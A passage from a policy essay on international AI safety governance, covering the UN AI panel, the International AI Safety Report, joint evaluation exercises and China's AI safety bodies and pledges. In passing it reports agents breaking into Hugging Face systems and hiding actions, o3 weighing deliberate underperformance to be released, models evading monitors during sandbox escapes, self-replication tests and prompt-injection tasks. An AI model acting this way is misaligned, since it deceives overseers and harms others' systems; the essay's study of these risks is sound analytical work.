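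The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. China voted in favour. The United States voted against, arguing that the UN had overstepped its mandate. The UN's *Panel Members* page nevertheless lists an American computer scientist, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota. American scientists can thus take part in work that their government rejects, much as they do at the IPCC.

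The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for a new UN dialogue on AI governance. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, education, child safety and security. Its main warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), an English-language story from China's state news agency, quoted at length from Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs. It reported that science can't guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing on the Geneva meeting and others around that time, suggests by its title that a common scientific starting point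 had not brought the two governments closer.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI addressed an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

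Bengio's three conditions closely match those in the International AI Safety Report seven months earlier. The UN panel's July report also repeats what the 2026 edition of the Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The Safety Report's ideas have therefore entered UN documents. But Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and Teresa Ludermir, a Brazilian computer scientist on the panel, advised on every main edition of the Safety Report. The match would be much better evidence of the Safety Report's influence if the three conditions had come from a group with no ties to it.

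Despite this overlap, the two groups define loss of control slightly differently. The UN panel uses the term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The International AI Safety Report requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. People did stop the agents at OpenAI, so that incident would probably not meet the report's definition. Diplomats who borrowed from both documents could sign a promise to prevent loss of control and later disagree about whether it had happened.

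Two days after the press release, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council, where the United States and China are permanent members. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that the agents had done things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that the companies had no convincing technical solution. Few scientists get to address the Council, but Bengio used the speech to call for action, while the report he chairs has to stay neutral on policy. A government that dislikes his speeches therefore has an easy excuse to dismiss the report.

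### A plan for dividing the work

In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues considered how a UN assessment and the British-hosted report could work side by side. The Carnegie Endowment published their paper, which drew on a workshop it had held with Oxford researchers. They argued that no single body could be fast, technically deep and open to every country at once. A broad assessment would interest countries that care more about sharing AI's benefits than about its extreme risks, but it would be slow and give governments more to disagree about.

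They therefore wanted to keep a yearly report on advanced AI separate from the slower UN process. It needed a permanent host, and they compared three candidates. They used "robustness" to mean the ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
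| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The institutes had the technical knowledge but came from a small group of mostly rich and friendly countries. The OECD had long experience with yearly expert reports but was unlikely to admit China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body of scientific organisations from around the world, would raise fewer political objections, but it often raises money one project at a time. Pouget and colleagues regarded the participation of the leading AI countries as an absolute minimum. The Science Council looks the most promising of the three by that standard, if several governments would fund it reliably.

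Governments followed only part of this advice. The International AI Safety Report became narrower and left broader questions to the UN. But the UN chose independent scientists who report every year, which Pouget and colleagues had advised against. They feared that such a panel would weaken the treatment of advanced AI and lose the political support that comes from involving governments in the drafting. The September press release suggests that the first fear was exaggerated, since the panel was quite direct about advanced agents. The American vote is consistent with the second fear, although the United States also left the IPCC, where governments approve the reports.

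The Carnegie plan also called for links between the two assessments, such as shared advisers, joint events and a formal agreement that the UN would use the yearly report. Pouget and colleagues warned against making the links too close, because delays or political trouble in one could spread to the other. With Bengio leading both, a campaign to discredit him would damage the two at once.

### Evidence from one institute

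UK AISI also supplies some of the evidence that the report assesses. The 2026 edition reproduces results from the institute's tests of whether models could copy themselves to new computers and keep running. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at the other steps. The report draws on hundreds of sources and doesn't rely mainly on British results, which weakens the objection a sceptic could raise about the host contributing evidence to its own report.

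Newer findings about models' written reasoning could be useful to every government that tests AI. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it for signs of cheating. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an example in which o3, given questions about dangerous abilities, wrote about whether to do badly on purpose so that it would be released. Without that text, an evaluator might have seen only a low score.

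Monitoring models by reading their visible reasoning is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), UK AISI reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when researchers ask them to. In another experiment, the institute told models to escape from weakly protected simulated environments while a monitor watched only their actions. Recent models evaded the monitor more often than earlier ones. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. The news site AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page reports that the institute also warned British policymakers that monitoring was advancing too slowly compared with the models.

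Rival governments could accept these results more easily than most. Chinese and British evaluators who rely on a model's written reasoning have the same problem, whoever built the model, and neither has to decide whether the other's country is an enemy. Chinese scientists could also repeat the experiments, though not on closed American models. They could use models that anyone can download, or a Chinese model such as Kimi K3, which British and American evaluators have tested jointly.

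UK AISI can publish a finding like this as soon as it is ready, but only in the name of the British government. The International AI Safety Report is slower, but if its next edition includes the results and China again nominates a member of the expert panel, that member will have had the chance to challenge them before publication. Chinese officials may find that more reassuring than another round of British tests.

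## The international network of institutes and China's absence from it

A British test result is more convincing abroad if institutes elsewhere can run the same test and get the same score. Nine countries and the European Union have worked on this since 2024 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, and China has never been a member.

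### From Seoul to San Francisco

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Its founding text, the Seoul Statement, promised "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes. It left open the goals and how to reach them, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and Kenya, which joined later in 2024. Germany and Italy signed the statement but have no seats of their own.

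The network's institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and the American institute chaired the meeting, according to SIIA, a software industry association. Their announcements included a mission statement, the results of a first joint test, and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST's fact sheet on the meeting.

In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) described the Network as more a gathering of organisations than an organisation itself. It had no secretariat and no written procedure for admitting members or making decisions. Its members were very unequal. CSIS put the typical institute's budget at around $10 million a year and the British one's at about $65 million. The EU's AI Office could investigate breaches of the law, while Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether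 they would set up an institute.

National interest was part of the plan from the start. CSIS urged the United States to lead the Network because the practices it agreed on would mostly affect American companies, and because the EU might borrow from them when writing rules for those companies.

### Three institutes and one maths test

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's freely downloadable model, on three public benchmarks: school maths problems (GSM8K), reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions (SQuAD 2.0), and a set of questions in 14 languages, which only the American institute ran. The institutes wanted to find out whether they could get the same results as each other, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation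 Models*. The questions were too easy to reveal much about the model itself.

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | Approach to SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2, at first 89.9 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

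On the maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, but their first scores were the furthest apart, at 89.9 and 96.4 per cent.

Staff from the three institutes shared their code and the model's outputs and read through the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's answer and the way each institute's software extracted the final number. A model that reaches the limit partway through its reasoning never gives an answer, and the software can mark a correct answer wrong if the number isn't in the expected place. With these settings aligned, Singapore's score rose by more than six points, though the British and American scores were still 1.6 points apart.

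The reading test exposed a different kind of disagreement, which nobody could fix by correcting code. F1 combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The Americans scored more than nine points higher than the British because they had deliberately spent more time improving their instructions to the model. Both scores are valid, but the American one is closer to what the model can do when someone tries hard, while the British one is closer to what a casual user would get. For a dangerous skill such as hacking, a government would mostly want the American kind of score. But a government that wanted its own country's model to look harmless could report the British kind and still describe its method truthfully.

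These institutes were on friendly terms, their experts met every week, and they were testing a public model on harmless questions. Even so, they needed each other's code and logs to explain why their results differed on school arithmetic. American and Chinese evaluators would have to exchange the same kind of material to explain different results on a hacking test, and neither government is likely to share it.

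### Ten languages and an AI judge

Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise. The institutes presented it at the Paris summit in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test the safeguards of two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaking", meaning attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

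This time Singapore ran the whole test on its own software, Moonshot, and sent the outputs to the other participants with a common marking guide. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin parts to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. On average, human markers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but on privacy the English answers were worse than those in several other languages.

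The institutes also had a third AI model mark the answers, because human marking is slow. It disagreed with the human markers in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Most often, the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the AI judge had passed the answer because of the warning. For example, the AI judge passed an answer that a human marker failed, about whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The answer mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what condition the hair must be in.

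Human marking also had problems. The Canadian institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was no longer improper. About 90 per cent of native Cantonese speakers live in southern and south-eastern China. An institute there could have said what counts as harmful locally, though some of its answers might have led to disputes about censorship.

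Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* concludes that testers should set their marking criteria beforehand and that a common testing platform saves a lot of trouble. Vij and colleagues add that translators should adapt prompts to each culture and that institutes should run every test several times.

### Agents, fraud and hacking

The third exercise dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of just answering questions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several changes made after the second exercise. The institutes used two AI judges instead of one, kept the judges' verdicts off the human markers' main sheets to avoid influencing the markers, and recorded problems such as invented facts separately from safety failures.

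Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of personal information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something criminal, and in others the request was innocent but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. One agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other in about 23 per cent. The AI judges disagreed with the humans more often than before, at rates of 15 to 41 per cent depending on the judge and the language.

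Some of this came from unclear definitions. Markers could not always agree whether it was harmful for an agent to send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Translators also caused technical faults by sometimes changing a name in the task but not in the tool the agent needed for it. A few agents detected that they were in a simulation. Seah and colleagues recommend making the tools more realistic and agreeing on the doubtful cases before marking starts.

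The British institute led the other strand, on hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU gave two models 119 practice problems from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each, and then varied one setting at a time. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of benchmark made far more difference than any of these settings. On the easier benchmark, each model solved about half of the problems on some attempts and failed them on others. A laboratory that allowed only one attempt could therefore easily report a different list of what the model can do.

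These findings help evaluators decide which settings they must agree on, but the findings may not last. Neither model gained much from being allowed more than a million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) per problem, whereas the Network later warned in its guidance that greater reasoning effort generally improves performance.

The second and third reports do not list the United States among the participants, although the hacking strand used an American version of one benchmark. Countries also had little to lose from the results, because the reports give scores without naming the models, and so no developer or government had to explain a poor score.

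### San Diego and the new name

Network members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference, and adopted the present name. Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to "evolving priorities". The name also suited the Americans, who had removed "safety" from their own institute's name six months earlier. It could make Chinese membership easier, because a Chinese body could agree to measure something without first settling what *anquan* means.

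In February 2026 the members published what they had agreed, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they design or run it;
- report their methods so that others can repeat the work;
- match the test to its purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use;
- check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when money is short;
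- describe each evaluation separately in a report;
- make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists;
- give estimates of uncertainty and make test conditions realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

They left five questions open:

- whether every test needs a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm;
- what to test first when time and money are limited;
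- which information to share and which to keep back;
- how flexible a standard report template should be;
- how to test a complete AI system, as opposed to the model inside it.

Few scientists would dispute the eight points, and a Chinese evaluator could probably agree to all of them. The harder disagreements are in the second list. Two governments could follow the consensus by publishing their methods "in principle" while withholding whatever seems dangerous, and still be unable to check each other's most important results.

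### Guidance for the easier tests

Members then turned the general principles into instructions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the Network's new initials, NAAIMES, is for independent evaluators who run existing tests and use software to mark the answers.

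It addresses the problem with the 2024 reading test. Evaluators should mark all answers in the same way, but they may tailor their instructions to each model to find the best it can do. To keep this fair, they should divide the questions into three separate sets. They explore with two to five questions, improve their instructions on 70 to 80 per cent of the total, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the reported score. Otherwise, they might find instructions that happen to suit those particular questions and mistake the result for a general ability. They should also record which company's servers ran the model and whether its safeguards were on.

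The guidance does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much AI helps a person do something, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. These omissions include most of what governments worry about. Serious hacking tests use agents, the best evidence on biological weapons comes from studies of how much AI helps people, and research on loss of control depends on how models tend to behave. NAAIMES notes that much of the advice also applies to agents, and members have chosen agents as their next subject. The first agreed methods are for the tests that matter least to an agreement on extreme risks, though it was sensible to start with the easier tests.

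Individual institutes have also proposed answers to the open questions. France's would start with the decision a test is meant to inform and do only the work that could change that decision. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises copying the setting in which people will actually use the system. Canada's industry department, ISED, published the Canadian institute's answer, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on its website. According to UK AISI, the Canadians argue for as much openness as possible but would withhold details of successful jailbreaks and sensitive data on weapons and hacking. That exception is reasonable, but it covers the results that rival governments would most want to compare.

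### How China came to be outside

At Bletchley, China joined the other governments in supporting an "internationally inclusive" network of research on the most advanced AI. Its representatives also attended the Seoul summit, where the Chinese company Zhipu signed voluntary safety commitments, but China did not sign the Seoul Statement. DigiChina reports that individual Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco meetings, though China did not become a member of the network of institutes.

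It isn't clear who decided that China would be absent from the network. DigiChina records three explanations observers gave in private: Chinese ministries were slow to create an institute, the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials feared creating an institute and then not being invited. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* adds that China wants to lead in AI governance and would not have wanted to copy a British and American idea to join a "Western-led club". *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), published in the state-run China Daily, objects that others should not exclude Beijing from setting global norms, which suggests that some Chinese commentators thought others had kept China out.

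The lack of an institute cannot fully explain China's absence, because Kenya and Australia joined without one. China also partly removed this obstacle in February 2025 by launching CnAISDA, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls its "self-described counterpart" to the foreign institutes. But in July 2026 the Network still listed the same ten members as in 2024.

### Arguments for and against Chinese membership

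The 2024 maths test provides the best argument for including Chinese institutions. Software settings caused three friendly institutes' results to differ by more than six points, so American and Chinese evaluators' results could differ by more, and each side could suspect the other of cheating. China can use common methods without being a member, since the Network publishes its guidance, its test software and many of its prompts. But the three institutes found their error only by reading one another's logs, and published instructions can't replace that exchange.

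Members might also warn each other sooner. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI website, argues that an incident in one region, such as a security breach in a widely used system, could have effects worldwide. China is an obvious country to exchange such warnings with. However, the Network's agreed texts are about how to test models and don't set up a warning system. Governments could send urgent warnings over a direct line without any change in the Network's membership.

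A further benefit would be fewer rival standards. CSIS warns that a company might have to prove its product safe by ten measures in ten jurisdictions, at great cost. A separate Chinese standard would add another. Sceptics can answer that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization already exist to negotiate standards, and that bringing disputes over standards into a small technical group could stop the group from working. Its members have needed almost two years to agree among themselves on the simplest kind of test.

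The most serious worry about Chinese membership is that China would learn something useful for building stronger AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that many safety techniques also make models more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it better behaved and more useful. Adan and colleagues mention methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities, which institutes might not want a rival to have, and tests that involve national security.

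But the Network doesn't share much of this among its present members. Adan and colleagues advised against giving all of them access to unreleased models, partly because some had weaker computer security than Britain and the United States. Anyone could download the models named in the first two exercises, and the benchmarks came largely from public sources, so a Chinese participant would have learned little that it could not have found online. The risk would grow as the Network moved on to agents and hacking. RAND itself sees a case for some engagement now, to build relationships that the United States might need later. It notes that both superpowers gained from work on the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

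Another objection is that China has no equivalent agency. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes CnAISDA as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body, so it might be unable to commit its members to anything. That would be a good reason to deny CnAISDA a vote, but a poor reason to keep Chinese engineers out of a joint test. The existing members already differ in type, and include a regulator and, in Singapore's case in 2024, a university centre.

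American politics may be the hardest obstacle to admitting China. The Trump administration has refused to support the latest International AI Safety Report and voted against the UN's scientific panel, and it could easily leave the Network if China joined. The Network might survive that departure, since the other members completed the second and third exercises without the United States as a listed participant. But they would lose the institute with the closest official relationship to most of the leading developers, and the Chinese partner they gained might share very little. Britain has particular reason not to admit China because it relies on those developers for access.

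### Observers, working groups and Singapore

Before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues proposed three levels of membership. Core members would vote and see all shared material. Associates would join working groups and see some of it, and observers would take part only in particular projects. China could be an associate, or individual Chinese institutions could be observers. They suggested the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has built its own test of whether models help with weapons; a governance institute at Tsinghua University; and CAICT, which has closer ties to the Chinese government.

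The proposal for short projects looks more practical than a new class of membership. A group with one task and an end date would not require anyone to decide China's status, and the members could let it expire if it failed. By contrast, Beijing might refuse a membership rank below Kenya's, and a Chinese university taking part as an observer could not speak for its government.

Singapore could also be a go-between. Its institute ran two multilingual exercises, knows how small differences in settings distort scores, and has put the prompts from the second exercise online. A Chinese laboratory could run the Mandarin part on the same two models and send its logs to Singapore, which would compare them with the earlier results. No American official would have to meet a Chinese one, and nobody would have to reveal a secret test. Both sides would have to trust Singapore's account of the differences,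 and other members might share less with Singapore if they thought it would pass their code on. They would have little reason to object if the tests covered school maths or copyright.

### Agreement among partners

So far the Network has produced agreement only among countries on one side of the rivalry between the United States and China. Its members have a common method for simple tests and some experience of finding out why their scores differ. That is more than the governments at Bletchley had, and it partly meets the first condition for an epistemic community's influence, which is shared tests of validity. We can infer very little from this about whether American and Chinese experts could do the same, and there is no sign yet that a joint test has changed any member's policy.

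The methods, such as dividing questions into three sets, don't favour either side, and Chinese evaluators can adopt the guidance without anyone's permission. But the purposes members attach to the work are not all neutral. The British government presents it as a way to build public trust in AI. On the day the consensus appeared, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) stated that CAISI takes part to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to advocate for American interests in the network.

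NIST also noted that the consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, and the July guidance builds most heavily on a NIST draft. An official in Beijing who reads these statements could reasonably see the Network's methods as an American standard backed by nine other sponsors, even though Singapore and Britain did most of the joint testing. Chinese engineers may copy the methods anyway because they work, but their government would find it awkward to acknowledge the source.

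## China's technical academy and its AI safety association

China has often taken up foreign ideas about AI governance by launching its own versions. For instance, it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. Singer explains in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that an idea lasts longer in Chinese policy if officials can trace it to Chinese roots. CAICT has adapted foreign companies' safety promises in this way, and CnAISDA is China's version of the AI safety institutes set up abroad.

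### How CAICT reaches companies and officials

The main job of CAICT's parent ministry is to develop industry. CAICT reaches companies through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. It acts as the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general. In February 2026 the alliance had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups, according to SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards. A former vice-minister of industry chairs the alliance's strategic committee. At a meeting that month, a serving ministry official told members that manufacturing was the main arena for AI, and put security tools and self-regulation last of four priorities.

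Ideas can also pass from the alliance to the government. In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up a "self-discipline" pledge for companies. Singer writes that these became the basis of China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If so, a voluntary text from the alliance may be an early draft of a regulation. But the order of events doesn't show where the ideas originated, because the ministry could have used the alliance to try out rules it already wanted.

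CAICT also writes long reports for officials and companies. In a June 2024 report, it called AI a "sword of Damocles" and argued that China needed a system for evaluating it. According to ChinaTalk, CAICT supported this argument with warnings about an AI "takeover" from the Western scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won a Nobel Prize later that year.

A month later, at a Communist Party meeting known as the Third Plenum, China's leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* notes that they placed AI safety alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. CAICT's report probably did not cause this, since officials spend months drafting such a decision, but it does show that inside the ministry's own research institute, loss of control was already an acceptable argument for testing.

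### What CAICT tests

The tests only partly matched the argument. CAICT's Fangsheng platform mostly checked for offensive or illegal content. According to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, one of the platform's benchmarks also seemed to look for "appeals for rights", presumably cases where a model asks for its own rights. This is a rather indirect test for loss of control. A model could make such appeals because it was trained on science fiction, and a model trying to escape supervision would have good reason to avoid them.

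CAICT gave a fuller account of its priorities in a 58-page report on 24 November 2025, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. It ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Serious dangers from existing systems came first. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries were a medium priority. CAICT rated loss of control and machine self-awareness "medium-low" because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely soon. It still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation for these risks.

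A reader can accept the whole description of the danger and still dispute this ranking. A government that waits until loss of control is likely may have little time to prepare, and experts disagree most about how likely that loss is. CAICT's evidence on self-awareness was also weak, because it cited AI agents that had talked to each other in a non-human language, and a program can switch to a more efficient code without being self-aware.

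CAICT did much more practical work on hacking. In the same November publication, it tested 15 downloadable coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used advanced tricks to get round the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time.

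The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners reached a more reassuring conclusion at about the same time. They tested seven leading models on attacking whole networks that had several computers and real defences. The models managed some simple tasks, but none got past defences such as a web application firewall, and the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat. The two results are compatible, since writing attack code is only one step in a break-in, but an official who saw only one of them could get the wrong impression.

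CAICT noted in November that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods but test for different things. Foreign evaluators concentrate on extreme risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese evaluators concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic law, policy and values. In January 2026 CAICT published *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a research report on AI safety governance. The report describes AI as harder to test than older kinds of software and proposes a common framework for industry, in which safety supports the spread of AI through the economy.

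The alliance presented a second version of its AI Safety Benchmark in February 2026, and Yu named a national testing and validation platform as one of the alliance's aims for the year. SESEC reports that the platform is meant "to spur innovation". The platform could give CAICT a larger testing role, but its stated purpose suggests it would serve companies that want to prove their products work at least as much as officials who want to find dangerous models.

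### The Chinese pledge beside the Seoul pledge

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among them, although the organisers had approached others. On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments that the China AI Industry Alliance (2024) had drawn up with CAICT. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and a subsidiary of ByteDance.

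Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because he found close similarities between them, including some identical wording. The table follows the eight numbered clauses agreed at Seoul.

| Seoul clause | Nearest Chinese promise | Match |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and consider outside evaluations | Manage risks throughout development and use; attack-test models before release or update | Close, but with no mention of outside evaluators |
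| II. Set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, and check whether a model has reached them | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" | Weak |
| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Outline how the company will identify and reduce risks | Partial |
| IV. Say what happens at a threshold, and in the extreme do not develop or deploy the model | None | Missing |
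| V. Keep improving these methods and follow new standards | Advance research on frontier safety | Partial |
| VI. Assign responsibility, roles and resources | Name a responsible leader and set up a specialised team | Close |
| VII. Publish what the company has done, and give trusted bodies such as governments further details | Disclose safety measures, and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks | Partial |
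| VIII. Explain how outsiders help to assess the risks | A general acceptance of oversight by "all stakeholders" | Weak |

The most important omission from the Chinese text is clause IV of the Seoul text, in which companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not bring its risks below their own thresholds. Without that clause, a company that signed only the Chinese text could find a severe risk, report it in the documentation and release the model anyway. "Baselines" might have become thresholds, but the Chinese text doesn't say that they concern severe harm or what happens when a model fails to meet one.

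The Chinese companies also made promises that were not in the Seoul commitments. They agreed to take suitable precautions when they release open-source models, to look for "data poisoning" (the planting of harmful material in training data), and to run regular simulated break-ins on their own systems. The open-source promise matters because Chinese developers publish so many of these models. But the Seoul signatories agreed to test their models for "severe and novel threats" by simulating attacks, while the Chinese companies' testing concentrates on reliability in areas such as education, healthcare and finance.

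Singer suggests that Chinese officials may have wanted to avoid firm limits while they were trying to encourage AI companies after several years of tough regulation. This seems plausible, and would mean the two texts differ most where a promise could cost a company money.

### The 2025 version, and compliance

In July 2025, CnAISDA launched a revised text at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, again under CAICT's leadership. The revision added a seventh commitment, to international cooperation, and rewrote the sixth. In the 2024 version of the sixth, the companies had promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, the only phrase that came close to describing loss of control. The new version, which the security news site Secrss (2025) reproduced in Chinese and English, drops that phrase and refers instead to the abuse of AI in "frontier fields" and "high-risk scenarios".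 The English title now used "security and safety", while the Chinese title still had the single word *anquan*.

Accounts differ on who supported this version. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from a second round of commitments. But Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the website set up by CAICT and the alliance showed five new companies (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) joining the original 17. The confusion may come from the opening of the revised text, which presents members of CnAISDA, not the companies, as launching it. DeepSeek may have remained a signatory of the first version without taking part in the second. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was on neither list.

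We know little about whether the companies have kept their commitments. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT asked them to report on their safety teams and test data by March 2025, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety frameworks as examples. By July the website had short descriptions of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found too generic to show what any one company had done. CAICT said it would encourage compliance through further disclosures and tests.

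Three Chinese companies have also signed the Seoul commitments. Zhipu signed first, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. All signatories were supposed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit that month. In October, AI Frontiers reported that none of the three had fulfilled its commitments. A month later, a table by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American group that campaigns on AI risk, listed Zhipu's framework as published and partly implemented. Zhipu may have acted in between, or the two organizations may use different standards for compliance. The table lists only Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented their frameworks, so weak compliance is not limited to Chinese companies.

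Chinese companies also have to satisfy the censors, and this affects what "safety testing" means to them. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration released standards that require developers to test a chatbot with at least 2,000 questions and to update the questions monthly. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". In *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), China Media Project found that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to these standards, and concluded that they probably understood their safety pledge in much the same way as the standards. The project also asked three Chinese chatbots about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Those from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's cultural policy, while Alibaba's named a few.

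That is a fair warning against reading the pledge as a promise to prevent catastrophe. The pledge calls for red-teaming but doesn't specify what testers should look for, so a company could comply by using the questions it already asks to satisfy the censors. But companies can test for more than one thing, and CAICT's coding study tested them for something that any government would recognise as dangerous.

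### The scientists' red lines

The concern about extreme risks came mainly from scientists. In May 2023, Chinese academics and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That October a smaller group of Chinese and Western scientists met near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The dialogues are unofficial, so participants do not speak for their governments. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only Turing Award winner, is a main convener. Bengio and Hinton have signed several of the dialogues' statements.

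The group's second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced its most specific agreement. The signatories listed five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
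- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

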